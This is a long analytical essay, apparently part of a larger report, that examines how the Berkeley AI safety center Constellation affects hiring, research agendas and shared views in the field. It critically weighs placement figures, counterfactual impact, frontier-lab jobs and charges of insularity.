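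The pay gap also affects where people go. Anthropic asks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time job there, and over a third of past fellows have taken one. Some of those fellows might otherwise have worked for organizations that test or criticize the companies' models from outside. Constellation expects its research managers to help the people they manage find jobs that suit their "skills and values", so it has a reason to tell fellows about those organizations. Giving Anthropic's fellows good career help would sometimes mean helping a strong candidate turn down a job at Anthropic.

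## How far Constellation affects who gets hired

Constellation can affect hiring in fairly ordinary ways. It finds people whom employers haven't noticed, puts them near those employers for a few months and makes introductions when a job comes up.

Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra, joined its policy team straight afterwards, and says the fellowship led directly to the job. Aryan Bhatt similarly went from working with Buck Shlegeris to a job at Redwood. Many people get safety jobs after a Constellation program, but it is harder to tell how many would have got the same jobs, or equally useful ones, without it.

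### The published figures

Constellation's main figure is that over 80% of the first Astra cohort went on to full-time AI safety work. It was already citing this figure in an August 2025 call for applicants, which described the jobs as roles at "top" safety organizations. In April 2026 bruce, a forum user apparently writing for Constellation, wrote that 80% "landed" full-time safety roles after Astra. On its website, Constellation says that over 80% are in such roles now.

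These claims differ slightly. A fellow who joined METR in 2024 and left for an ordinary software company a year later would count in bruce's version but not in the website's. The number stayed the same while the wording changed, so Constellation may have counted once and not checked again. It doesn't explain how it counted or how many fellows there were. If the cohort had the planned 20 or so, "over 80%" means at least 17 people, and each person accounts for five percentage points. Constellation doesn't appear to have published a figure for the second cohort, whose last fellows were due to finish in June 2026.

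In early 2026 Anthropic reported that over 40% of the first cohort of its own fellows had joined the company full time, which means at least five to seven hires if the cohort had the planned 10 to 15 people. A few months later it wrote that 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. That is a weaker claim, because some people turn offers down, and the range suggests that at least one later cohort did worse than the first. Anthropic's latest figure is that over a third of past fellows have taken a job there, which could mean several dozen people.

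The oldest figure dates from 2023, when an ARC Evals employee counted the colleagues who had come through Redwood.

| Figure | Reported by | Out of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three employees and two people on trial | ARC Evals employee, 2023 | Not given | People at ARC Evals who came through Redwood's training, hiring or staff |
| More than 15 people | Constellation, October 2023 | Not given | Former trainees working on AI safety at seven organizations |
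| Over 80% | Constellation, August 2025 | First Astra cohort, around 20 planned | Moved to full-time roles at "top" safety organizations |
| 80% | bruce, April 2026 | Same cohort | Got full-time safety roles after Astra |
| Over 80% | Constellation, 2026 | Same cohort | Now work full time in safety roles |
| Over 40% | Anthropic, early 2026 | First Anthropic cohort, 10 to 15 planned | Joined Anthropic full time |
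| 25% to 50% | Anthropic, spring 2026 | Previous cohorts, sizes not given | Received a full-time offer |
| Over a third | Anthropic, late 2026 | Past fellows, number not given | Took a full-time job at Anthropic |

Every figure comes from an organization that ran the program or hired from it.

### What Redwood and Anthropic contributed

Redwood deserves most of the credit for the ARC Evals hires. Constellation was still a Redwood project at the time and helped run the training, so nobody can fully separate their contributions. But the number of hires is poor evidence about Constellation's current programs, which are quite different from a bootcamp.

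The same is probably true of Gabe Wu's testimonial on Constellation's website. The four-week program that Wu praises there was probably REMIX, which Bergal says Wu attended.

Anthropic makes the job offers in its own program. Constellation's role in the first cohort is unclear, so it may not have contributed to the "over 40%" figure. In later cohorts, when Constellation handled applications and interviews, it could have accepted someone Anthropic's recruiters would have rejected, or helped a fellow do better work and so get an offer. But Anthropic would presumably have hired some of its fellows no matter who ran the process. Constellation probably had more influence over which people Anthropic hired than over how many.

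### Where former participants work

Constellation names employers but doesn't publish how many people went to each. Its testimonials and staff page make it possible to identify a few.

| | Employers Constellation lists for the first Astra cohort | Identifiable participants from any of its programs |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | Redwood, METR | Aryan Bhatt and Alex Mallen (Redwood), Michael Chen (METR), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (AI Futures Project), Henry Sleight (Constellation) |
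| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Gabe Wu (OpenAI), Erik Jenner (Google DeepMind), Felix Binder (Meta) |
| Governments | The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute | Martin Soto (UK AI Security Institute) |

Seven of these ten people seem to have been in the first Astra cohort. Of the other three, Mallen and Jenner were visiting fellows and Wu took the short course. That leaves at least ten of the 17 or more successful fellows whom an outsider can't identify from Constellation's own pages. The split between sectors in the last column means very little, because Constellation mostly chose whom to quote.

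It's also unclear from the names what counts as a safety job. Binder is a research scientist at Meta, which Constellation doesn't list among the safety employers, so the 80% may or may not include Binder. Sleight works for Constellation itself. Lifland and Dean created their own jobs, which is arguably the best outcome on the list but isn't the same as getting hired. Constellation could clear up most of this by publishing a list of alumni who agree to it, with their employers, roles and start dates.

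### Why a high placement rate can mean little

Astra tests and interviews its applicants much as an employer would. A fellowship that chose people well would have a good placement rate even if it taught them nothing, because many of them would have found jobs anyway.

Placement rates are least informative for the visiting fellowship, because its fellows must already be working full time on AI safety before they arrive. Its rate would be close to 100% on the first day. Any benefit has to come from something other than bringing people into the field, such as moving them to more useful jobs. Alex Mallen's account of getting a job at Redwood is an example.

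A program's effect on hiring is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For example, if a fellowship took 100 people and 80 of them later had safety jobs, but 50 of those 80 would have found such jobs anyway, the program would account for 30 placements.

Even 30 may be too high, because some of those fellows will have taken posts that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled. If that is true of half of them, the field has gained 15 people. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the number who would have succeeded anyway, which nobody knows for Astra.

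| Would have found safety jobs anyway | Placements due to the program | If equally good candidates would have filled half of those posts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 30 |
| 50 | 30 | 15 |
| 70 | 10 | 5 |

The placement rate is 80% in every row. An empirical Astra fellow can cost at most roughly $117,000 before staff and office space, so 100 fellows would cost about $11.7 million at that rate. Each additional placement would then cost $195,000 in the first row, $390,000 in the second and nearly $1.2 million in the third. These figures do not deduct posts that others would have filled.

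That deduction probably varies a lot by type of job. If research vacancies attract far more qualified applicants than other vacancies, as the organizers of the Generator Residency reported, a fellow who gets a research job is more likely to have displaced someone. The runner-up may still do useful safety work elsewhere. Founders like Lifland and Dean displace nobody and may create jobs for other people.

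The example also treats each placement as either caused by the program or not, when often the program only makes it happen sooner. Mallen's statement covers only the year after the fellowship. One grantmaker told Bergal that a career grant and a different fellowship had made them useful much faster, but that they would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway. A program that gets someone started a year early has added one year of work. That year is worth more to people who expect dangerous AI soon.

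### Evidence from surveys and from MATS

Bergal reports that 60% of respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey of career influences put at least one program or organization that her team was funding among their top four influences. Respondents wrote these down without a list to choose from, which makes the result more convincing.

Only nine people named Redwood, including seven who named its MLAB or REMIX courses. Six named MATS. University groups came up far more often, but they also reach far more people than the bootcamps taught, so seven mentions may be a good result for the courses. Bergal's list of influences, which goes down to those with five mentions, doesn't include Constellation. This suggests that few people at that point thought of the office as a major reason for their career, though some may have written "Redwood" when they meant the office. It isn't evidence against Astra,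 which hadn't started yet.

The survey is limited as a measure of programs because it mostly reached people who had stayed in the field. Anyone who attended a bootcamp and then went back to ordinary software work was unlikely to be asked.

Bergal's career stories also show how hard it is to credit any one program with a hire. Wu joined a group at Harvard that discussed catastrophic risks over dinner, then attended a workshop in California, took part in REMIX and interned at Redwood. He later ran Harvard's AI safety group and worked with the Alignment Research Center, and several people persuaded him to join OpenAI. Any of these might have been necessary, so if each program counts Wu as its own success, he will be counted several times.

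MATS has published more about its results than Constellation has. Its winter 2023–24 program is a particularly good comparison because it overlapped with the first Astra cohort and shared four of its mentors. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives the scholars' own guesses about how they would otherwise have spent that winter:

- 24% might have done independent alignment research without a mentor.
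- 21% might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment.
- 13% might have done independent alignment research with a mentor.
- 13% might have taken classes.

Scholars could give more than one answer, so somewhere between 24% and 37% of them might have been doing alignment research that winter without MATS. Constellation's figure for Astra dates from more than a year after the fellowship ended, so others would have had time to find a way into the field. If Astra's fellows were similar, the 20 in the first row of the example is probably too low, and 50 seems reasonable, though it is still a guess.

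Timing also makes Astra's 80% hard to compare with results elsewhere. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, about scholars who continued after the main program, reports that 61% were working full time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Astra's figure might be higher only because its fellows had about a year longer to find jobs.

In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), a broader survey of earlier MATS alumni, 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, which looks almost the same as Astra's figure. That total includes 49% who were working or interning somewhere and 29% who were doing research independently, often precariously between grants. A program could truthfully report either 49% or 78%, depending on whether it counts independent research. One respondent had applied for safety jobs for years and was starting to doubt that continuing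 was worthwhile.

Only 72 of the MATS alumni (46%) responded. The true share doing alignment work would be about 36% if none of the others were doing it, and about 90% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have done well tend to be more willing to respond. Readers can calculate this range because MATS publishes its response rate, but they can't do so for Astra.

The surveys are more useful for showing how a fellowship helps people get hired. MATS surveyed 123 alumni in 2025 about what they thought the program had done for them. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a better résumé or reference mainly helps one candidate beat another, unless it lets an employer avoid a bad hire or fill a post that would have stayed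 empty. Astra offers all of these benefits, so some of its effect is probably on who gets a job rather than how many good people work in the field.

### A better comparison

The best way to estimate Astra's effect would be to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. Selection for these programs seems imprecise enough to make that worthwhile. *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places. Scores were good at removing weak applicants. But a standard coding test that predicted who got in didn't predict how mentors later rated them, and everything in the applications together explained only a modest part of those ratings. People just above and just below the cutoff may therefore be quite similar, and MATS had about 63 people on its waiting list.

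Constellation must have similar records for Astra, but a single year's cohort is probably too small to give a conclusive result, so it would need to combine several. If 17 of 20 fellows got safety jobs and 11 of 20 applicants who narrowly missed selection did, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27 points either way.

Some applicants who were narrowly rejected would also have joined another program. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts Astra in the same competitive tier as MATS and the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships, though its author says the grouping is based partly on feel. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, a recent mathematics and computer science graduate describes being rejected by Astra, OpenAI's fellowship and eight of nine MATS mentor groups before getting into MATS through the ninth. If Astra had accepted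 this person and they had then found a safety job, Constellation could have counted the job as a placement, even though they might well have found one through MATS anyway.

Astra and MATS sometimes lead to jobs at the same employer. Bergal describes a student who joined Redwood through MATS, much as Bhatt did through Astra. Comparing Astra with no program at all would therefore exaggerate what it adds. A donor deciding whether to fund Astra or a larger MATS would learn more by comparing Astra's participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place and went elsewhere.

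### Whether a job at a frontier lab counts

Constellation treats frontier labs as a good destination. It names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the employers of successful fellows. When it advertised for a talent lead, it gave the move from a fellowship to a frontier lab as an example of a transition to support.

The case for fellows joining labs is that safety staff there can test models before release and put safeguards into products that millions of people use. Labs will also keep building more capable models whether or not any particular fellow joins, and many people would rather the labs had good safety teams.

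Opponents answer that a strong safety team helps a company build the systems they are worried about, because it makes the company's products easier to sell and its assurances easier to believe. Safety staff can also move to teams that make models more powerful. Someone who agrees with MIRI that companies should stop the race toward superhuman AI could reasonably count some of these placements as losses.

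People inside the labs disagree too. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September over the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in the following days, partly because of the resignation and partly because company chief executives called for a slowdown. Critics can cite the resignation as a warning against joining a lab. But the announcement probably carried more weight because Coxon had worked at Anthropic, which is an argument for having people inside the labs who worry about AI risk.

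Part of the dispute is about what lab staff do. In the 2024 MATS survey, one of the 72 respondents, or 1.4%, reported working on capabilities. MATS had first published 7%, but lowered the figure after removing people who fell outside the survey's scope. Including two eligible alumni who answered late would raise the count to three of 74, or about 4%. These numbers are small, but some alumni on labs' safety teams had ticked both "alignment" and "capabilities", so even the people doing the work don't always see a clear line between the two.

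The published hiring figures don't consistently separate safety jobs from other AI jobs either. Anthropic wrote that members of its first cohort had joined "to work full-time on AI safety". When it later gave the range of 25% to 50%, it mentioned full-time offers without specifying safety work, and by then it was also recruiting fellows for work outside safety. For its new residency for senior technical people, Anthropic aims for every resident to be able to continue in full-time "AI research", at the company or elsewhere, although it describes the program's wider purpose as making AI safe and beneficial.

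People who agree on the facts could reach very different totals. Suppose that 12 of the 30 additional placements in the earlier example were at frontier labs. Someone who values those jobs as much as nonprofit jobs would count 30 successes. Someone who thinks they do no good would count 18. Someone who thinks each does as much harm as a nonprofit job does good would reach a net total of six.

The disagreement matters somewhat less than it seems to, because a lab could probably replace a fellow who turned down an offer with someone nearly as good. The labs pay well and have far more applicants than places. A fellow who joins one may therefore do less good than supporters hope and less harm than critics fear. This is less true of people with rare skills, and of anyone who would push the lab to be more careful when the next candidate would not.

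## How far Constellation shapes research agendas and the Berkeley network

Constellation says on its fundraising profile that many researchers report doing better work, or even changing direction, because of collaboration there. A change of direction could matter more than a job placement, which adds one person to the field, because an idea that spreads through a shared office can redirect several organizations at once, even if the idea is mistaken.

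Constellation doesn't report how many people told it they were doing better work, what they had been working on or what they switched to. The claim is plausible, since most researchers benefit from able colleagues, but people who have received free meals and a desk are also likely to speak well of the center. In their testimonials, Sam Marks and Erik Jenner credit it with influencing their thinking, but in terms too general to check against a particular project. Researchers are also poor judges of whether their own work has improved. Someone who drops an unfashionable project for one their colleagues admire will probably feel it was a good decision whether or not it was.

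### How views travel through the building

In 2024 a visitor planned to spend a few weeks at Constellation, partly to learn how technical AI safety had changed since September 2023. The visitor thought it would be quicker to ask directly, so they asked in Constellation's Slack. Five people replied, three of them anonymously, and the visitor posted the answers on the Effective Altruism Forum with their permission.

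- Zach Stein-Perlman wrote only that AI control was on the rise.
- Neel Nanda, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, reported that many leading teams were now focusing on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Nanda thought them very promising but said they hadn't yet clearly beaten simpler methods on a real task. Testing for dangerous capabilities had also become a major focus.
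- One anonymous member saw much better "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait in order to study it. The examples included unpublished work at Redwood. The same person saw more discussion of "safety cases", or structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and thought Anthropic and Google DeepMind were planning for them sincerely.
- Another said that more people were working on defenses against jailbreaks, partly because of companies' safety commitments and commercial interests. This person had also heard rumors of failed experiments on how to supervise AI systems, which nobody had published.
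- The last estimated that information security was a top-three priority for perhaps twice as many people at Constellation as a year earlier.

In one thread, the visitor heard about unpublished research and failures that would never appear in a paper. A researcher in another city who relied on publications would have missed both, and might have spent months repeating one of the failed experiments. This is the best argument for Constellation's claim that being there improves people's work.

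Most of the answers covered what had become popular, not whether it deserved to be. The visitor had asked for that, among other things, but a newcomer looking for a project could easily take "on the rise" as a recommendation. Control is also Redwood's specialty, so people in a building Redwood created would be especially likely to notice growing interest in it. That interest did spread well beyond Berkeley, and by March 2025 London had hosted a conference devoted to control, for researchers from frontier labs and governments among others. But anyone could read the papers by then, so the spread of interest doesn't show how much the office contributed.

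Nanda's answer on sparse autoencoders was more useful because it gave a reason for doubt, which mattered more than the top teams' excitement. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its work on the inner mechanisms of models, according to Celia Ford's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, a publication about AI.

By posting the thread, the visitor passed Constellation's view of the field to people who had never been there. One of them suggested changes that weren't in the Slack answers: more attention to mathematical proofs of safety, to defensive technologies, and to the risk that a few people could use AI to gain too much power. Readers looking for a summary may treat the Slack answers as a survey of Constellation, or even of the field, though they came from only five volunteers.

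### Pressure to agree

In its 2023 critique, Omega reported that ten or more people, five of them Constellation members, had felt pressure to conform or defer to others at the office, for example in conversations over lunch, and had felt less free there than they would have liked. Larks, a forum user, objected that these complaints were too vague to judge. Omega revised the passage on April 4 and conceded that the complaints were vague, but kept them because it thought the problems were worse at Constellation than at comparable offices.

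Larks's criticism was fair, and the revision only partly addressed it. Omega still gives no example of anyone withholding an opinion or abandoning a project.

A junior researcher should usually listen when an experienced one says that an experiment will fail. But deference causes problems when people repeat an opinion without saying where they got it. Suppose ten people at Constellation tell a visitor that control is the most promising approach, but nine of them believe it because the tenth does. The visitor will probably count one judgment as ten. The tenth person is also worse off, because colleagues who would have spotted a flaw have stopped looking for one.

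Omega gave a clearer example from outside the office. At a machine learning camp in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23, a speaker reportedly told participants that only Paul Christiano had a good research agenda, and that he sent all his research ideas to Redwood. The speaker reportedly concluded that participants should aim to work at Redwood, or at Christiano's own Alignment Research Center if they were smart enough, but said they weren't. This reminded Omega of how people talked about MIRI between about 2015 and 2017. MIRI had published little that outsiders could assess, so people who recommended it were mostly trusting its staff. MIRI later said that the research directions it had been pursuing had failed.

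This is only Omega's account of one unnamed speaker at somebody else's event. If accurate, it shows that people could base career advice on admiration for those around Constellation, without much argument. It doesn't show that anyone at Constellation encouraged this.

There is also some evidence of open disagreement. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood has written that he has been dismayed for years by how heavily the field emphasizes interpretability, Nanda's specialty, as a safety strategy. Both are prominent in the same small community, and neither seems to have suffered for the disagreement. But Omega's complaint was about people who felt unable to speak, and a new fellow hoping for a job risks much more by disagreeing publicly than a well-known researcher does.

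### The comparison with the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research center at Oxford University, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that studied large questions about humanity's future. It closed in April 2024, after the university had stopped it from hiring and raising money. In *Express interest in an "FHI of the West"* (2024), Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, asked people interested in a successor to say so. The post led to one of the more careful public discussions of Constellation's intellectual culture.

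Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had spent time at FHI, said that Constellation had some of FHI's virtues but lacked others. When asked what was missing, he gave the example of a person arriving with a theory about how aliens might build advanced AI. At Constellation, people would discuss it for fifteen minutes over lunch, ask how it would help them, and go back to work. At FHI, four people might spend three hours discussing it at a whiteboard, and one of them might volunteer to draft a paper.

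Cotton-Barratt said these were caricatures, and he hadn't visited Constellation for a while. He wasn't sure Constellation should change, because concentrating on what seems most important has real advantages. He thought the drawback was fewer very novel ideas. He also thought people at Constellation shared more assumptions than people at FHI did, so it would have been easier at FHI to start a conversation about whether AI risk was real at all.

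In the comments on *Express interest in an "FHI of the West"*, someone who worked at Constellation and was closely connected to it replied that other commenters were overlooking people's jobs. FHI employed many people to study whatever they chose, while most people at Constellation had employers who wanted them to do something else. The commenter thought there was also a cultural difference, but probably a smaller one. They added that Constellation might now be the best place in the world to get good answers about the aliens, especially for anyone with a practical reason to ask.

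Cotton-Barratt accepted that jobs mattered but thought their main effect was to create a culture. At FHI, people hired for other work had often joined in on the big questions of the day, and he had felt less drawn to do so as a visitor at Constellation.

These accounts fit together fairly well. If most people in a building have deadlines, visitors learn without being told that long speculative conversations are unwelcome. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is jobs, Constellation could pay a few people to choose their own questions, and Astra's independent route is a small step in that direction. If the cause is culture, those people might soon start asking how their ideas would help, like everyone else. Cotton-Barratt wondered about setting aside rooms for more open-ended work, but suspected that the rooms would need a strong identity of their own.

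The shared assumptions are harder to explain by people's jobs. Constellation exists because its founders thought AI was dangerous, and it mostly admits people who agree. One forum writer from the Bay Area AI safety community said its members typically expected transformative AI within 5 to 15 years and put the chance of an AI takeover at 5% to 70%. The writer preferred discussing what followed from such views to repeatedly defending them to people who disagreed.

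That preference is understandable, since people get little done if they have to keep justifying their field. But people who agree that the subject is urgent can still disagree about a lot, because estimates of 5% and 70% lead to very different decisions. Someone near the lower end might accept considerable risk to get the benefits of AI sooner, while someone near the upper end might want to stop its development altogether.

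FHI was selective too. In Cotton-Barratt's view, it depended heavily on Bostrom's willingness to turn away people who would add only a little and to cut short discussions of unimportant points. It also invited professors with other interests, which helped keep it from becoming an echo chamber. So how narrow a selective place becomes depends on whether the people choosing its members want some who will disagree with them.

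### A common outlook

In *aog's Shortform* on LessWrong, Aidan O'Gara argued that people's views on advanced AI were "suspiciously correlated", as if they came more from friends and popular writing than from independent reasoning. O'Gara, who posts as aog, was recruiting there for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI safety.

O'Gara described two especially influential groups. One included MIRI, LessWrong and organizations campaigning to pause AI. Its members thought catastrophe likely and wanted to stop or delay development. The other consisted of Constellation, Redwood, METR and Anthropic. Its members worked on practical safety techniques and collaborated with AI companies to make the best of AI's existing path. O'Gara added that most people within each group disagreed on many important questions.

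*AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a similar division with a different method. It used AI to summarize the tweets of about 740 influential accounts and sort the accounts by their views. Two of the five resulting groups were a "Pragmatic Safety Establishment" and the "High P(doom)ers", people who think an AI catastrophe is very likely. This suggests that the split is visible outside Berkeley, but the method depends on an AI's reading of public posts and doesn't show whether anyone acquired their views at Constellation.

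A member of Google DeepMind's safety team replied to O'Gara that the team had its own outlook, though Constellation's was the closest to it. Shlegeris said that Google DeepMind's safety staff were at least as similar to the people at Constellation, Redwood and METR as Anthropic's safety staff were, and probably more so. He thought Anthropic as a whole was very different because it took the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals much less seriously.

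The DeepMind employee then suggested treating Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Constellation as three separate groups. Shlegeris would have put Google DeepMind's safety staff and Constellation together, since the differences within each group were probably larger than the differences between them. aog agreed that this was reasonable and that one could draw the lines at many levels.

Shlegeris knows these people well, but has an interest in the answer, since a Redwood researcher may not want outsiders to confuse Redwood's views with those of a company. If Shlegeris is right, Constellation and Anthropic disagree about one of the main dangers that Constellation exists to prevent, even though Constellation helps to run Anthropic's fellowship.

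Another commenter complained that O'Gara's suspicion of correlated views would be hard to disprove. Someone replied that people could easily disprove it by showing that they can defend their views under scrutiny. Good arguments are a reason to accept a view, but they don't show how a person came to hold it. Someone may adopt an opinion from friends and learn excellent arguments for it later, or reason independently and explain the conclusion badly.

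O'Gara saw value in such groups because they let people develop an idea without defending its foundations each time or deferring to outsiders who start from different assumptions. For example, researchers working on how to supervise advanced AI can compare methods without first debating whether the whole approach is doomed. O'Gara wanted more groups, because people inside one find it hard to see the gaps in its thinking, and praised Epoch AI for developing its own views, including later forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI and more optimism about making it safe.

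Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, have both given Constellation testimonials, so both have evidently been welcome there. Their forecasts differ about as much as any among people who take advanced AI seriously, so Constellation's members don't all share a single forecast.

### Constellation among Berkeley's groups

People from MIRI often worked at Constellation in its early days, but the two organizations now have quite different strategies. MIRI campaigns for a halt to AI development, and Constellation recruits for two of the companies MIRI wants to stop. The table summarizes the main relationships.

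| Group | Known links with Constellation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Created the center and supplies five Astra mentors | Concentrates on AI control |
| METR | Used the office in its early days, as ARC Evals | Mostly tests models |
| Coefficient Giving | Main known funder, with 13 employees mentoring for Astra | Funds groups across the field |
| Anthropic | Pays for a fellowship that Constellation helps run | Builds and sells frontier models |
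| Epoch AI | Its director has used the office | Has expected slower progress toward advanced AI |
| FAR.AI | None documented | Runs its own shared office |
| MIRI | Staff used the office in its early days | Campaigns for a halt |
| Lightcone | None documented beyond events and shared acquaintances | Runs LessWrong and its own venue |

Some people have connected several of these groups at once. In 2023 Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, METR's original home, and sat on Redwood's board. Ford notes that Christiano had earlier worked at OpenAI, later led safety at the American government's AI center, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has hired from frontier labs, Coefficient Giving and Longview. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field where few people have the right experience, but it means there are fewer independent opinions than organizations.

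Lightcone seems less closely tied to Constellation than its location suggests. One commenter on *Express interest in an "FHI of the West"* placed it firmly in a Berkeley tradition shaped by MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills. In another LessWrong discussion in 2024, Habryka said Lightcone could no longer receive money through Open Philanthropy. Another participant explained that Good Ventures had ruled out grants to groups that build up the rationalist community, even for their other work. Habryka thought most of what the wider network of effective altruists in AI safety did was harmful, and said he had tried to get the effective altruism community to shut down or disappear.

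Richard Ngo, one of Astra's first advisers, was unconvinced that this made the groups separate. He compared them to Christian denominations that argue over theology but attend each other's churches and support many of the same laws. Members saw huge differences that seemed small to everyone else. He thought that, when it mattered, most of the groups came together to support AI legislation, warn policymakers and promote safety research.

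Ngo's description would be more useful to a senator deciding whether AI safety groups are a single lobby. Habryka's seems more accurate for research agendas, because a funder who supports one group and refuses another changes which projects happen, even if they share many friends.

### Gatekeeping and the charge of insularity

Omega called Redwood a gatekeeper because it trained newcomers through MLAB and chose who could work in the office beside the field's main funder and some of its best-known researchers. Omega worried that Redwood's faults would therefore affect people who had never worked for Redwood.

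Constellation has since taken over much of that role. Besides a desk, people it turns away miss early news of the kind that appeared on Slack and the chance to get a reference from its network, which Astra encourages applicants to supply. They could still apply for space at FAR.AI's office, join MATS or publish on LessWrong, though these have their own entry requirements. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective site linked to LessWrong, researchers must earn the trust of existing members, and working professionally in the field isn't enough.

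Ford's article argues more broadly that as AI safety research moved out of universities, researchers built a separate world with its own training, funding and places to publish. She says they often work, live and socialize together in a handful of buildings in a few cities, so they may mistake groupthink for truth. Ford doesn't name Constellation, but few buildings, if any, seem to fit her description better. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of both Transformer and Constellation, as the article discloses, so it is difficult to dismiss the article as an attack by outsiders.

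Some of Ford's evidence is about how people choose collaborators. Alex Altair, who had recently recruited a research team, told her it was much easier to consider people he already knew, because he had to vet a stranger from the beginning. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, had asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. One common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

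Ford's other evidence is about research topics. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the surge of interest in models' internal mechanisms on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. Ford also cites researchers who examined claims that AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue their own goals. They found that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers on the subject, and warned that people worried about such behavior might read too much into the results.

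The complaint about rediscovered methods is probably the most useful, because anyone can check it by comparing papers. Hendrycks's complaint is harder to assess, since leaders and grantmakers may have promoted the topic, but students may also have chosen it because the early results were exciting.

Readers who replied on Transformer thought much of this was out of date. One said training programs had recruited mainly from effective altruist and rationalist circles before ChatGPT, but were now trying to attract outsiders, for example by advertising on LinkedIn. The same reader said people did safety research in a range of places, including companies, governments, universities and nonprofits, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison.

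Another reader wrote that most MATS scholars published at major conferences, and that a British government program offering £15 million in grants could fund only half the projects it wanted to. The *AI 2027* team had worked closely with advocates of the rival view that AI is a normal technology. A third reader argued that every fast-moving field was insular and that outsiders would only slow it down. But someone who ran a safety program agreed with Ford that researchers were too keen to make quick progress along familiar lines and too slow to check their assumptions.

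Conference papers and outside recruits are good answers to the charge that nobody beyond the community sees or joins the work. The range of organizations is a weaker answer, because a company, a nonprofit and a government institute may look independent even though the people who set their research priorities trained together and meet at Constellation. The comparison with academia also needs care, because professors can be cliquish too, but thousands of departments don't usually share one main donor.

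### Three explanations for similar views

People at Constellation may think alike because it admits people who already agree, because they depend on the same funder, or because they change their minds after they arrive. These explanations could all be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Timing | Co-authorship | People who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation selects people who already agree | Views match before arrival and change little | Many partnerships begin before arrival | Keep their views |
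| A shared funder favors certain work | Topics change after the funder's priorities do, including at grantees elsewhere | Partnerships follow grants more than time in the office | Change topics when they change funders |
| People change their minds there | Views change after arrival, and sooner than among similar people elsewhere | New partnerships form among people who met there | Keep views they understand the reasons for, but may drop those they adopted to fit in |

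Nobody seems to have tested these predictions. Public information suggests that selection explains a good deal of the agreement. Visiting fellows already work on AI safety when they apply, and Astra expects applicants in its strategy stream to know a lot about catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that few of them question whether the risks are real. Selection explains less of the agreement about methods, since someone can fear AI without having an opinion on control or sparse autoencoders.

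A shared funder could have a large effect on which views are represented in the network without asking anyone to change their mind. One LessWrong critic complained that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to support people trying to stop AI companies. If so, such people would find it harder to work full time and would be scarcer in places like Constellation, even if everyone there were sincere. This effect is hard to establish from the outside, as the case of Lightcone illustrates. A group may lose a funder because their views have diverged, or it may speak more freely because it has already lost the money.

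Both Shlegeris and a member of Google DeepMind's safety team thought the team's outlook was close to Constellation's, although Google pays its staff and DeepMind is based in London. This suggests that people can arrive at similar views without sharing an office or depending on Coefficient Giving, perhaps because they read the same papers and face the same practical problems. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some of the team's members visit Constellation or follow its Slack.

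Most of the direct evidence that people change their minds at Constellation comes from what they have told Constellation themselves. Alex Mallen's move from a visiting fellowship to Redwood is somewhat consistent with this idea. But the new job may have changed Mallen's work more than any argument at lunch did, much as the insider in the FHI discussion would have predicted.

Constellation could learn more with a simple survey. It could ask applicants for the visiting fellowship to rank their research priorities and give their main reasons, then ask again when they leave and a year later. Applicants who narrowly missed a place could answer the same questions. If both groups moved toward control at the same rate, a new paper or model release would be a more likely cause than the office. If only the fellows moved, their reasons would show whether they had learned something or just knew what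 their colleagues thought.

Visiting fellows would be better subjects to study than Astra fellows, for whom changing topics or writing a joint paper with a mentor is part of the program. A new partnership between a visiting fellow and someone from another organization would be better evidence that meeting at Constellation led them to work together.
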